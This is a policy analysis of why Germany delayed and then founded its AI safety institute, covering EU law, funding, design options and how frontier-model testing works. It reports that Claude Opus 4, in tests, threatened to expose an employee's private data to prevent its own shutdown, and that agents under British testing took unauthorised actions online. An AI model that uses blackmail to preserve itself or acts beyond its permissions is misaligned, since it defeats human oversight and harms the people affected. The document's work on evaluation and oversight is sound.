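Germany's partnerships with Britain and France have different uses. The British institute is the template for the German one and has the most experience with advanced AI models. Because Britain is outside the EU, Germany cannot rely on EU bodies for access to British results. France is subject to the same AI Act as Germany, and its cybersecurity agency has already written guidance with the BSI. A joint test could therefore help both countries advise their companies under that law.

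In its June position paper, the German industry association Bitkom (2026) also asked for close coordination with other countries' institutes and with the AI Office. It wanted the German institute to join existing work on evaluation. This makes sense for a new institute with few staff, since repeating a British test in Germany would add little unless the British result was in doubt.

### What changed at home

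For a long time, the summits had little effect on German policy. In November 2023, a member of the digital committee asked whether the results from Bletchley were influencing the negotiations on the AI Act. Christmann replied that the influence ran more the other way, because Europe's work on the law had shown other countries that they needed to discuss the subject. When asked at the same meeting about the institutes planned in London and Washington, Kluckert said that Germany had no plans for one.

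The nomination of Krüger was one of the few concrete steps, and it required no new organisation. Attending was also cheap. Travel and accommodation for Bletchley cost about 48,500 euros, according to figures the federal government gave the Bundestag, and most of it went on one flight in a government aircraft. A government can sign a declaration without the permanent staff and expensive computing power that an institute needs to test models.

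The June 2026 decision to create the new institute is the strongest evidence that participating in the summits eventually mattered. The institute does what the Seoul texts describe and is to cooperate with the bodies they encouraged. But the alarm over Claude Mythos in spring 2026 is a more likely trigger for the decision than the Seoul summit, which had taken place two years earlier. The summits probably made the decision easier to carry out, because by then Germany had a foreign model to copy and partners to ask for advice.

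The summits also left the government with a coordination problem. In 2023 the economics and justice ministries led on the AI Act, while the digital ministry handled the G7 talks. The United Nations had its own advisory body on AI. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the digital committee, thought all these forums were difficult to bring together. Christmann welcomed the number of forums but said later meetings would have to produce more concrete results. Germany can now send one institute to technical meetings, although the BMDS and the BMI still share political responsibility for it.

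### Following the EU or working through it

Critics can argue that Germany mostly followed the EU at the summits and cared chiefly about its industry. Kluckert's account of the negotiations supports the first claim. When the AfD asked how the EU's positions at Bletchley had differed from Germany's, the government answered with a link to a speech by the president of the Commission, without indicating what Germany would have done differently.

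Habeck and Wissing both emphasised opportunities, and Wissing warned against a competition for the strictest regulation. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, a member of the digital committee said that Bengio had accused Germany, France and other countries of undermining the planned rules for general-purpose AI to protect national companies such as the German developer Aleph Alpha. Christmann did not accept this. She said that the government wanted a quick agreement and good conditions for European developers. It wanted transparency rules to apply to the development of models and most other duties to apply to their use.

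Other politicians shared the government's concern about European industry. Reinhard Brandl, a Christian Democrat then in opposition, told the committee that 73 per cent of large models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. He wanted rules that would let Europe produce more of them. The liberal FDP, which was in government, and the AfD also asked about opportunities or more business-friendly rules. A different German government might therefore have taken much the same position at Bletchley.

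Germany let the EU speak for it on the summit declarations, which had no legal force. The AI Act is binding and industry had more at stake in it, and Germany put more effort into that negotiation. It formed its own position with France and tried to change the EU's.

The best argument for working through the EU is that its rules can be enforced. Under the Seoul texts, a developer can ignore a German official who asks for information about a model, whereas under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer and fine it. Germany could hardly have gained such powers over American companies on its own, because a company is much less likely to give up the whole European market than the German one. A common EU position at the summits also kept member states from contradicting one another while they were still negotiating the AI Act.

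Germany could have joined the network of institutes earlier without weakening its position in Brussels. France took part in the same EU negotiations as Germany and still joined the network as a founding member. The EU was the better place to make rules, but the network was more useful for learning how to test models. By relying on the EU, Germany got binding rules for models but almost no expertise of its own in testing them, and it needed that expertise in 2026 to judge Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

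## Why Germany first did without an AI safety institute and then changed course

For two and a half years after the Bletchley summit, Germany had no institute for testing advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, France and others followed. Successive German governments pointed to the EU and took no further action, though none seems to have decided against an institute. This changed when the National Security Council took up the testing of AI models because of Claude Mythos.

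### What the government said before 2026

Germany came closest to refusing an institute soon after the Bletchley summit, when Daniela Kluckert told the Bundestag's digital committee that there were no plans for one. The AfD then asked in writing whether the government was planning an institute and, if not, which existing body could do the work. In January 2024 the federal government replied that it was following the British and American announcements, and that it was pursuing its own approach with the AI Act by regulating and supervising AI within the EU. It did not say whether it was planning an institute, and it did not name an existing body.

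This can be read as a polite refusal, but a law does not give German officials the ability to test models, and the government did not claim that it did. Four months later, the government supported cooperation between AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit.

In September 2024 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, asked which authorities would enforce the AI Act. The federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024) that it wanted an efficient structure that made clever use of scarce resources. It could not yet say what role the BSI would have, and its draft budget for 2025 contained no money for the planned law. The Christian Democrats had not asked about an institute, so its absence from the answer proves nothing. But the government had probably not got far with an institute, which no law required, since it had not yet chosen the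 authorities for a binding law with a deadline.

The governing coalition collapsed that November. The new government under Friedrich Merz took office in May 2025 and created the BMDS, which brought most digital policy into one ministry. At first the new government's position was much like its predecessor's. In July 2025 the Bundesregierung (2025) told the AfD that the EU's AI Office was directly responsible for general-purpose models and would also watch for unforeseen risks and report them to the member states. Germany planned no national rules for models. The government also pointed out that research programmes and supervisory authorities could take part in the cooperation agreed in Seoul. This was probably the best argument anyone made for doing without an institute.

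This looks much more like inaction than refusal, because in none of these statements did the government consider an institute and give reasons against it. Inaction was comfortable because the government could refer to the EU whenever somebody asked.

### The bodies that stood in

The BSI came closest to doing an institute's work, with its test methods and guidance. In July 2025 the government said the agency needed new powers to monitor the cybersecurity of AI systems. It also named the International AI Safety Report, to which the head of DFKI had contributed, as one of its sources on what advanced models can do. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an institute for AI safety and security in Sankt Augustin and Ulm, which works on AI in fields such as aviation and transport.

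The state also paid for research. According to the government's July 2025 answer, five university AI centres, whose work included AI safety, received a total of 50 million euros a year. Interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethical AI received a further 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024.

None of these bodies had the job of examining each new frontier model and telling ministers what it could do. The AfD's questions in 2025 exposed this gap. One concerned tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its shutdown. The AfD, citing a press report, wrote that the model had done this in 84 per cent of the scenarios. Anthropic had published the tests two months earlier, but the government replied that it had no further information. A specialist could have told the ministry within a day how artificial the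 scenario was and whether it was a reason to worry about models already in use.

### How the objections held up

The government argued that the EU was responsible for AI models, which was correct for enforcement of the AI Act. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, as Pralle and colleagues point out, and the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market, not by any one country's exposure. If a new model could break into the radio network of the German police and fire brigades, it would be an emergency for the German interior ministry, but the AI Office might treat it as one item in a European assessment.

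Germany had relied on the EU for knowledge of frontier models, but the case of Mythos showed that the EU lacked this knowledge too. In June 2026, the EU was still trying to get access to frontier models to check them for cybersecurity risks, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had officially agreed to cooperate. Bloomberg had reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would receive Mythos, but the agency could not comment on the report even after several days of enquiries.

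Another objection, which even supporters took seriously, was that an institute would duplicate existing bodies. Germany had plenty of AI security experts, but this had not led to tests of the newest models, and by late October 2026 the BSI had still not run its own tests of Mythos. The objection mainly affected the institute's form, as the government built it out of the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur instead of starting from scratch.

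Cost was a weaker reason. The British institute was expected to cost about 60 million euros a year, and Germany spent nearly as much in 2024 on the five university centres and the interdisciplinary projects together. Most of the German money paid for other kinds of research, so the government could not simply have redirected it. Still, Germany could clearly have afforded an institute. The shortage of people who can test such models was probably a bigger obstacle.

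Germany had no frontier developer to examine, but the government does not seem to have used this as an argument against an institute. British officials can visit Google DeepMind in London, while a German institute would depend on American companies for access. Yet the British institute's best-known pre-release tests were of two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Bitkom attributes this voluntary access to the quality of the institute's research, from which the developers benefit. A country without a leading developer also has fewer ways to learn what the models can do, so it arguably needs an institute more.

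### How the case for an institute held up

Supporters of a German institute promised that it would bring access to models, expertise inside the state and a voice abroad. Events in 2026 undermined the promise of access most. According to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, an article by CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to take part in the release of Mythos. Bitkom counts nine countries with institutes, including France, Japan and Canada. If both are right, seven of these countries had an institute but took no part in the release.

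A German institute founded in 2024 would most likely have been the eighth AI safety institute. The American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's newer models suggests that a foreign government can also cut off access suddenly.

The case for expertise is stronger because it would hold even if no developer ever let Germany test anything. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, argued that Germany could not count on partners to share what they found, especially if it concerned their own national interests. Partners would also need a contact in the German government who could judge the information and act on it. Without one, Berlin might not act on a warning from London.

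The effect of Germany's absence from the international network of institutes is harder to judge. Fox and Leicht complained about it, but nobody has identified a network decision that went against Germany because of it. Germany more likely missed out on practice in joint testing, which leaves no public record.

### Three proposals

Fox and Leicht work for KIRA, a think tank on the risks and effects of AI. Their article appeared in the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background on 17 March 2025, three weeks after the federal election. KIRA sent it the same day to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the federal register of lobbying. KIRA did not send the article to the BMI, which now leads on the institute together with the BMDS. The article also mentions an open letter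 from the time, in which German AI researchers complained that a "second wave" of institutes was forming abroad while Germany lacked a coordinated approach.

KIRA wanted the institute to have a narrow mandate with three tasks. It would spot new trends in AI and their political consequences early, advise the government on AI and national security, and carry out technical research on threats that AI makes possible. It would not write rules or study the effects of AI on society in general. KIRA also wanted the institute to eventually gain access to classified information.

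Pralle and colleagues mention a broader design that a group of researchers proposed in October 2025. They apparently mean the concept for a German AI Safety Institute (DAISI) by Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI and four colleagues from CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg. Baum wanted a "roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, leading developers, German industry, science, politics and authorities such as the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. He said Germany should not simply build another centre and add to the fragmentation. The group's guiding principle was to enable AI and not to slow it down.

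Bitkom's position paper came last, in June 2026. Bitkom wrote that the government was already planning an institute, so the paper concentrated on how to build one. Bitkom wanted the institute to study how frontier models affect national security, especially through cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It wanted the institute to stay out of employment law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, and to leave data centres and competitiveness to other parts of government.

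| | KIRA, March 2025 | DAISI researchers, October 2025 | Bitkom, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Warn and advise the government | Connect science, industry and authorities | Test frontier models and report to ministries |
| Range of subjects | National security only | Broader, with links to standards and industry | National security and sovereignty |
| Structure | Company owned by the federal government | Shared roof over existing bodies | Company owned by the federal government, attached to the BMDS |
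| Yearly funding | About 60 million euros | No figure in CERTAIN's summary | At least 75 million euros after the first two years |

KIRA and Bitkom wanted almost the same thing, a fast, well-paid team separate from the regulators, and both took the British institute as their model. The researchers were more concerned about what Germany already had. Each plan also suited the people who wrote it. DFKI and CISPA could expect a place in any joint organisation. Bitkom represents nearly all the big global technology companies, which would rather show their models to scientists than to a body that can punish them. Bitkom may still have been right, because an institute without powers of its own depends on what developers choose to show it.

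For a year these ideas had no visible effect. The government's July 2025 answer about the EU's responsibility for models came four months after KIRA's letter and did not mention an institute. The letter had gone to ministries of the outgoing government, and one of them, the digital and transport ministry, by then no longer existed in that form.

### From Mythos to the decision of 8 June

The debate changed in spring 2026. On 7 May, German lobbyists warned in the letter *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026) that AI models could now carry out multi-step attacks on company networks by themselves. They relied on the British institute's tests of Mythos. The lobbyists had to use British results to inform German politicians about a danger to German companies, which was itself quite a good argument for a German institute.

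Before the decision, CERTAIN wrote that Mythos had made the question more urgent. The BSI, the BMDS and the BMI were already discussing it with one another at the time.

On 8 June, the National Security Council decided to create the institute. The government had set up the council only the year before, to react quickly to crises and threats. At the same meeting, the council decided to review the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in an emergency. The opening summary of Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) assigned this review to the new institute, but the news agency dpa's fuller report, *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, makes clear that it was a separate decision.

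According to dpa, the institute was to pool the state's capacity to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern AI models. It was also to exchange more information with similar institutes abroad and work with international partners towards common standards. It had no name yet, and the government left its location open.

The Council was thinking mainly of cyberattacks. CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced models* reports that the decision followed Council discussions about what more capable AI meant for cybersecurity. Pralle and colleagues also read the decision as mainly about cybersecurity. The safety half of the institute's task seems to have been much less developed. dpa illustrated it with an AI that suggests a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film, a problem that would not normally concern the Council.

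The choice of the Council suggests that the government had come to see AI testing as a security matter. In January 2024 the economics ministry had answered the AfD's question about an institute by treating the subject as a matter of regulation and Germany's attractiveness for business. By June 2026 AI testing was on the Council's agenda alongside a war zone and emergency supplies. A Council decision also needed no new law, so the government could begin at once with staff from two existing agencies.

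### The ministers' reasons

Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger explained the decision at an EU meeting in Luxembourg. He wanted world-class experts who could quickly test and assess new models such as Mythos and advise the government and the administration. A BSI spokesman added that the two ministries in charge wanted to move fast because the technology was developing quickly.

When the institute began work at the end of August, officials gave broader reasons for it. In dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, Wildberger said that Germany needed a capable institute to keep up with the pace of development. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt called it the basis for Germany to catch up internationally in AI. BSI President Claudia Plattner spoke of digital sovereignty as well as a decisive change in the security situation.

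The American order and the break-in at Hugging Face probably contributed to Germany's change of course. Dobrindt's reason is nevertheless the least convincing, because an institute that tests other countries' models will not give Germany a model of its own, though it may reduce Germany's dependence on other people's judgement.

Business welcomed the decision. The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) called it an important signal and asked for close links between research and practice, mentioning its members' work on test methods. The day after the decision, Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with the United Kingdom, the United States and France. This comparison was generous, since the British institute had over 250 employees and the German one had none of its own. At the end of the month, the association of German AI companies registered a demand for a national institute to prepare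 for AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to the Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), although the Council had already decided to create one.

### How much Mythos explains

The release of Mythos explains the timing very well. The government had had KIRA's proposal for almost 15 months and the Seoul statement was two years old, but neither had led to a decision. The Council acted within a few months of the release. Wildberger named the model when he gave his reasons, and the decision mainly concerned the kind of danger Mythos had revealed.

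The government could have responded to the alarm over Mythos by giving the BSI more staff, asking the AI Office to act or paying a university to run tests. It chose an institute on the British model at least partly because Britain already had one, and because researchers and think tanks had spent a year explaining how Germany could copy it. The earlier pressure therefore probably explains the choice of an institute better than Mythos does.

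The AI Act may also have played a part, which neither side of the debate discussed. The Bundestag adopted the KI-MIG three days after the Council's decision. The government could hardly build an institute around the Bundesnetzagentur until it had decided who would supervise AI. By June 2026 that question was nearly settled, and the BMDS had a year's experience. If Mythos had appeared in autumn 2024, it would have caused the same alarm, but the government was then falling apart and no single ministry was in charge of AI.

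Germany would probably have founded an institute eventually even without Mythos, because many of its partners already had one. Internal records could show how close it was to doing so. If the BSI and the two ministries began their talks before the model's release, Mythos mainly sped up an existing plan. If they began afterwards, the 2025 proposals had supplied ideas but had not led the government to act.

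## Building AISI Deutschland

AISI Deutschland opened on 31 August 2026 without a ceremony or photo call, dpa-AFX reported. For now it is a virtual institution that uses existing staff and structures at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. In a second phase, the BMDS wants it to cover more subjects and have more capacity. The government has not yet decided on its legal form or long-term funding, and it is not yet clear which developers will let it test their models.

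### The first phase

The two ministries in charge have asked the institute to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI models for Germany, advise the federal government and make the country more resilient. Pralle and colleagues add that it should also share security-relevant findings with business and civil society in an organised way. For example, if it learned that new models could easily break into a common type of hospital software, it should tell hospitals as well as ministers.

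The two agencies are looking mainly at what leading models can do in cyberattacks at first, but they are also increasingly concerned with loss of control, the danger that people can no longer stop or correct a powerful system. This account comes from *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a notice that relays the federal announcement and calls the institute a "think and do tank". It appeared on invest-in.berlin, a site promoting the city's economy.

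The institute has no regulatory powers, and the BSI has said that it will not do market surveillance. If the institute found a model dangerous, it could tell the developer and the government but could not forbid or delay the model's release.

The government has published very little about how the institute works. The table shows the position in mid-November 2026.

| Subject | What was public |
|---|---|
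| Head | No name |
| Staff | Existing staff of the two agencies, but no number |
| Budget for 2027 | No figure |
| Computing capacity | No information |
| Evaluations | The agencies are examining leading models but have published no results |
| Legal form | Undecided |
| Location | Berlin for the first phase, undecided for the second |
| Start of the second phase | No date |

Some of these gaps exist because the government is undecided. In October it told members of parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding and would build it up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

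The British institute, which the German government has named as a model, started much faster. Bitkom writes that the British institute recruited a team of leading researchers and experts from AI companies in its first 11 weeks. AISI Deutschland was 11 weeks old on 16 November and had apparently not yet named a head. The comparison is a little unfair, because Germany chose to begin with existing officials, who could start work at once. But these officials also have other duties at their agencies, which were short of AI specialists before the institute existed.

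### Which dangers to study

The narrowest option is to study only cyberattacks. The association of German AI companies seems to lean toward this option, judging by its entry in the Lobbyregister. The BSI already has experts in this field, and the results are fairly easy to check, because a model either gets into a computer or does not.

Bitkom also wants the institute to cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, a range similar to that of the British institute. This would be harder for Germany to staff, because the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur don't specialize in dangerous viruses. The institute would need help from a body such as the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency. The test questions might also have to be secret, since good questions about making a pathogen are themselves useful to someone who wants to make one.

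Researchers at DFKI have proposed the widest range of topics for the institute. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), they also want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement.

| Range of subjects | Who favours it | A question the institute might ask |
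|---|---|---|
| Mainly cyberattacks | Association of German AI companies | Can the model take over a small firm's network by itself? |
| Also weapons, loss of control and manipulation | Bitkom | Can the model help a layperson to obtain a dangerous pathogen? |
| Also everyday harms | DFKI researchers | Does the model treat job applicants fairly? |

The argument for the broadest scope is that everyday harms affect far more people. A biased ranking program may already have deprived thousands of applicants of an interview, while no one has yet used a chatbot to start an epidemic. Bitkom replies that other authorities already deal with employment, consumer protection and data protection. Its members would benefit if a well-equipped institute avoided these subjects, but the point is correct. The Bundesnetzagentur has real powers to investigate recruitment software, but no German authority is responsible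 for finding out whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

The middle option therefore seems best while the institute is small. The institute could still help supervisors with test methods without taking over their cases. For instance, it could show the Bundesnetzagentur how to check a language model for bias.

The government has not chosen between these options, and its statements support different ones. The National Security Council was concerned mainly with cyberattacks. dpa-AFX describes the institute's safety work as dealing with unintended errors, which could include many everyday harms. The institute is also to advise on the economic potential of AI, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026).

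This last task could cause trouble, because an office that reports on both the benefits and the dangers of the same model may come under pressure to emphasise the benefits, especially if ministers want to attract the company that made it. Wählisch points to the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

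Delay also has a drawback. Pralle and colleagues point out that developers want to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may later take on regulatory work. A company that is unsure may decide to wait.

### Which models to test

The obvious candidates are the general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as posing a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In practice, models above this threshold are very large and expensive.

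This limit would miss some dangerous models. A genome language model learns from DNA sequences in much the same way as a chatbot learns from text, and it might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. It can be much smaller than a leading chatbot and cannot do tasks such as writing emails, so it may not count as a general-purpose model. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should examine such specialised models if they create comparable risks. They also want a definition that does not depend on today's technology and that includes models anyone can download.

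But they warn that a wide definition could overstretch the institute. Thousands of specialised models exist, and a team of 20 people could perhaps test a few of them thoroughly in a year. The institute could instead list each year the abilities that worry the government most, such as breaking into hospital networks, and then test the models most likely to have them, whatever their type.

Models that anyone can download would be a sensible place for the institute to start. It needs no permission from the developer to test them, and it can repeat the tests as often as it likes. These models also matter for security because nobody can withdraw them once criminals have a copy. However, the most capable models are often not available for download.

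### How an evaluation works

The institute has apparently not published its procedure, but evaluations of advanced models mostly follow the same steps. Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model in six weeks, and the institute wants to know whether the model could take over the computer network of a small German town hall.

AISI Deutschland and the developer first negotiate an access agreement. The developer can refuse, because no law obliges it to show the institute its model. The agreement settles which version the institute may test, for how long, who may see the results and whether the developer can comment before publication. It also settles whether the developer will switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Testers usually ask for this because criminals may find a way around the safeguards, and a refusal reveals little about what the model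 could do without them.

The testers then build a copy of a typical town hall network, with perhaps 20 computers, some outdated software and a file that the model has to reach. They should not use a published exercise, since the model may have seen the solution during training. They also ask a human expert to try the exercise. If the expert needs two days, a minister can understand what it means when the model needs an hour.

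Next, the testers give the model tools, such as a program for typing commands, and let it try many times. A model's behaviour varies between attempts, so one success is weak evidence that it is reliable. If the model reaches the file in six of 30 attempts, the best estimate of its success rate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere between 10 and 40 per cent.

Failure is harder to interpret. If the model never reaches the file, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. This is one reason the staff's skill matters so much, as a weak team will tend to conclude that models are harmless.

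The testers also read the records of the attempts to check that the model solved the exercise rather than exploiting a mistake in the test network. They can then repeat the exercise with the safeguards switched on to see how much protection these add.

At the end, the institute writes a report. Bitkom wants reproducible results and regular assessments that the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries for digital affairs, the interior and defence can all use. The report on the town hall should give the model's success rate, compare it with the expert's work, and show which ordinary precautions stopped the model. The findings on precautions would probably be the most useful to German officials, because the BSI could pass them on to every town hall in the country even if the developer ignored the report.

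How much computing power the institute needs depends on which models it tests. A developer normally runs its unreleased model on its own machines, and the testers send it requests. The institute has to run models that anyone can download itself, and the largest ones require expensive hardware. The British institute has priority access to state computing resources. Bitkom considers secure infrastructure a precondition for access, since a developer will not entrust an unreleased model to an office that might leak it.

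In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch concludes that AISI Deutschland needs strict controls on outside access, constant monitoring, clear limits on what agents may do and an independent review of serious incidents.

These safeguards also make some tests less realistic. A model without internet access cannot look up the manual for an unfamiliar program, as a real attacker would, so the test may underestimate what the model can do. The institute could give the model a stored copy of useful websites, which would be safe but soon out of date. It could also allow limited internet access while a member of staff watches, ready to cut the connection. The stored copy should be the default, because the BSI would find it hard to warn the public credibly about an intruder that its own colleagues had released.

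### Why developers may refuse

AISI Deutschland depends on the goodwill of companies that its two parent agencies may one day investigate. Pralle and colleagues think an institute inside such agencies may struggle to get confidential access.

The Bundesnetzagentur has the right to ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models. Suppose a developer shows AISI Deutschland an unreleased model, and the testers find its safeguards easy to bypass. A year later, the Bundesnetzagentur investigates a German firm whose product contains the same model. The agency might use what it learned from the test to ask the Commission to act.

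A fine of three per cent of worldwide turnover would be 600 million euros for a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros. The company's lawyers would probably advise against showing the model voluntarily, because it would risk such a fine and get little more than a second opinion in return.

Cooperation between the two German agencies makes this worry more plausible. In its March statement on the KI-MIG bill, the BSI (2026) called its cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur the heart of the project and essential for effective market surveillance. This helps the applicant in Hamburg, whose case may need both agencies' knowledge, but is less reassuring for a developer deciding whether to share a secret with one of them.

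The risk is easy to exaggerate, however. A developer that refuses to show a model to the German institute does not escape the Commission, which can demand information about the model anyway. At least one leading developer also supports the institute. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) shows that in August the company registered its lobbying for an AI safety institute in Germany and offered its experience from abroad. This does not commit OpenAI to providing models, but the company would hardly have lobbied for an institute it feared.

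Separating the institute from regulators does not guarantee access to models either. Even the British institute, which has no enforcement powers, has had difficulty getting some models before release, according to press reports that Pralle and colleagues cite. Developers may want to launch quickly or obey orders from their own government. Anthropic did the latter in June when it blocked foreign users, and a better design for the German institute would not have changed that.

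### Keeping secrets from the regulators

Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share general findings about advanced models with the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, but no confidential information about a particular developer that the agencies could use for regulation.

In the town hall example, the institute could tell the BSI that several new models can exploit outdated file servers and that dividing the network into separate areas usually stops them. It could not say which model did best or how the testers got around that model's safeguards. The BSI could still warn the town halls, but neither agency could use the findings to take action over the most dangerous model.

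The separation therefore means that a serious finding may have no consequences. As Wählisch points out, institutes of this kind generally cannot make a company improve its safeguards or delay a release. They also have a reason to be polite to developers, because one that feels badly treated may not provide its next model. A company can mention in its own report that a government institute tested its model, without revealing what the institute found or whether the company fixed it.

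Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrections, when the institute must involve the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office, and when it should inform the public. This conflicts with a strict separation of testing and regulation, since developers will see any such rule as a way for test results to reach the regulator.

Computer security experts have dealt with a similar conflict for years. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells the vendor first and publishes the flaw after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The access agreement could include a comparable rule, so that developers would know it before they signed. The institute would keep ordinary results confidential, but if it found a danger to life or critical infrastructure, the developer would have a fixed time to reduce it before the institute informed the AI Office.

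Some of them would refuse to sign, and the institute would then see fewer models. This seems an acceptable loss. If the institute knew that a model could switch off hospital equipment but was not allowed to tell anyone with the power to act, its access would do little for patients.

In the first phase, even simple separation is difficult because the institute's work is done by employees of the agencies that should not receive its secrets. The Bundesnetzagentur already has a partial solution in its chamber for policing and migration, whose staff answer only to the chamber while they work for it. The two agencies could likewise assign certain people only to the institute, store its data separately and bar these people from enforcement cases for some time after they leave it. But the agencies have so few specialists that losing even one would noticeably reduce their capacity for other work.

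### A federal company or part of an authority

A separate legal form would make this easier. The institute could stay within an authority, become its own authority or become a state-owned company. KIRA and Bitkom favour the company, and Pralle and colleagues call it a promising option. They have in mind a GmbH (limited liability company) with the federation as its only owner.

They point to SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, as an example. SPRIND is a GmbH that pays for risky inventions, and since 2023 a special law has given it more freedom than other federally funded bodies. Two of its freedoms would suit an institute that has to compete with technology companies.

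Bodies that depend on federal funding normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn, a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot*. SPRIND may make exceptions itself when it has compelling reasons, so it does not have to ask a ministry each time it negotiates with a candidate.

The other concerns the budget. Federal money is normally tied to a financial year and a purpose. SPRIND may manage 30 per cent of its yearly federal allocation more freely, carrying money over into later years and moving it between approved purposes. On a budget of 75 million euros, the institute could manage 22.5 million this way. If a developer postponed a model from November to February, the institute could carry over the money for the tests instead of rushing to spend it by December.

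A GmbH does not have these freedoms automatically. SPRIND has them because the Bundestag passed a law, and the institute would need one too. Bitkom thinks a cabinet decision could create the company quickly, and a law on pay and access to classified information could follow. The KI-MIG took about ten months from the ministry's draft to its entry into force. If a law on the institute took as long, AISI Deutschland would keep its present form for most of 2027, even with a ministry draft ready today.

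A state AI security institute does not have to be a company. The British institute is part of the ministry for science and technology but can pay more than the rest of the civil service. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether German public law could offer similar freedoms. If it could, the government would not have to found a company.

France has not created a new legal entity. Wählisch describes its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security as a combination of four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. The first phase of the German institute is similar but has only two partners, both regulators. Adding a research centre such as CISPA or DFKI would bring it closer to the French model and to the umbrella structure proposed by Kevin Baum and his colleagues, as summarised by CERTAIN. This could be done without a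 new law, but more people would have to be consulted before every decision.

Setting the institute up as a company would not make it politically independent either, because the federal government, as the only owner, would appoint the director and could give instructions. This would keep the institute accountable to elected politicians, but a minister could also tell it to drop an awkward study. The law could prevent this by guaranteeing the institute's freedom to publish its scientific results, with exceptions for secrets. Wählisch recommends this freedom, along with stable funding and open research priorities.

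Bitkom would attach the company to the BMDS alone and involve the other ministries as needed, because shared leadership slows decisions. The BMI will probably want to keep its share of the leadership, because the institute's most urgent work is on cyberattacks, the field of the BMI's own agency, the BSI.

### Pay and staff

In June, Digital Minister Wildberger promised world-class experts, some of whom the institute is to recruit abroad. These experts also have offers from other employers. Pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023, according to a report by the payroll company Rise cited by Pralle and colleagues. Rise's customers may not be typical of the whole market, but few people in the field would dispute that pay has risen.

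Bitkom expects such people to come mainly for the task, the freedom to work quickly and the chance to work with other excellent people, as long as the pay is not too far below what they could earn elsewhere. It therefore wants the government to start by hiring an internationally respected technical head, who would then choose the founding team. In Britain, the prime minister personally helped recruit the first experts.

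This order makes sense, but Germany has so far done the opposite. The government has started with two agencies and an office in Berlin, and has not yet appointed a head. A well-known researcher might hesitate to lead an institute with no settled legal form, budget or subject. But some candidates would like to decide these things themselves, and an early appointment would still allow that.

Security checks could be another obstacle, because the institute may handle classified material. Checking someone who has lived in several countries can take many months, while an AI developer can make the same person an offer within days.

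### What it should cost

KIRA proposes funding of about 60 million euros a year, and Bitkom proposes at least 75 million. Both amounts are not far from the British institute's 66 million pounds, which Bitkom converts to a little over 76 million euros. For the first two years combined, Bitkom wants at least 100 million euros.

The British institute has more than 250 employees and spends up to about 300,000 euros a year per employee, including salaries, research and other costs. At the same rate, 60 million euros would pay for about 200 people. Germany could begin with far fewer, since it can share results with Britain and France and does not have to test every model itself.

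The government estimated that the two agencies' new work under the KI-MIG would cost 15 million euros a year. The institute would cost four to five times as much, although it would supervise nobody, and members of the Bundestag may well ask why. The best answer is that a single successful attack on a large hospital group or power company can do more damage than the institute would cost in a year, though nobody can say how many attacks it would prevent.

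Bitkom wants the government to release the money in stages, as the institute finds suitable people. This would keep taxpayers from paying for an expensive office without experts. But it could also deter experts, who may not want to move to Berlin for an institute whose funding depends on how many others join. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee the salaries of the head and the founding team for several years and release the rest later.

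In October the government mentioned up to 250 million euros for secure AI. This money is for a framework contract on AI platform services, as mobiFlip explains, not for AISI Deutschland.

### Berlin, for now

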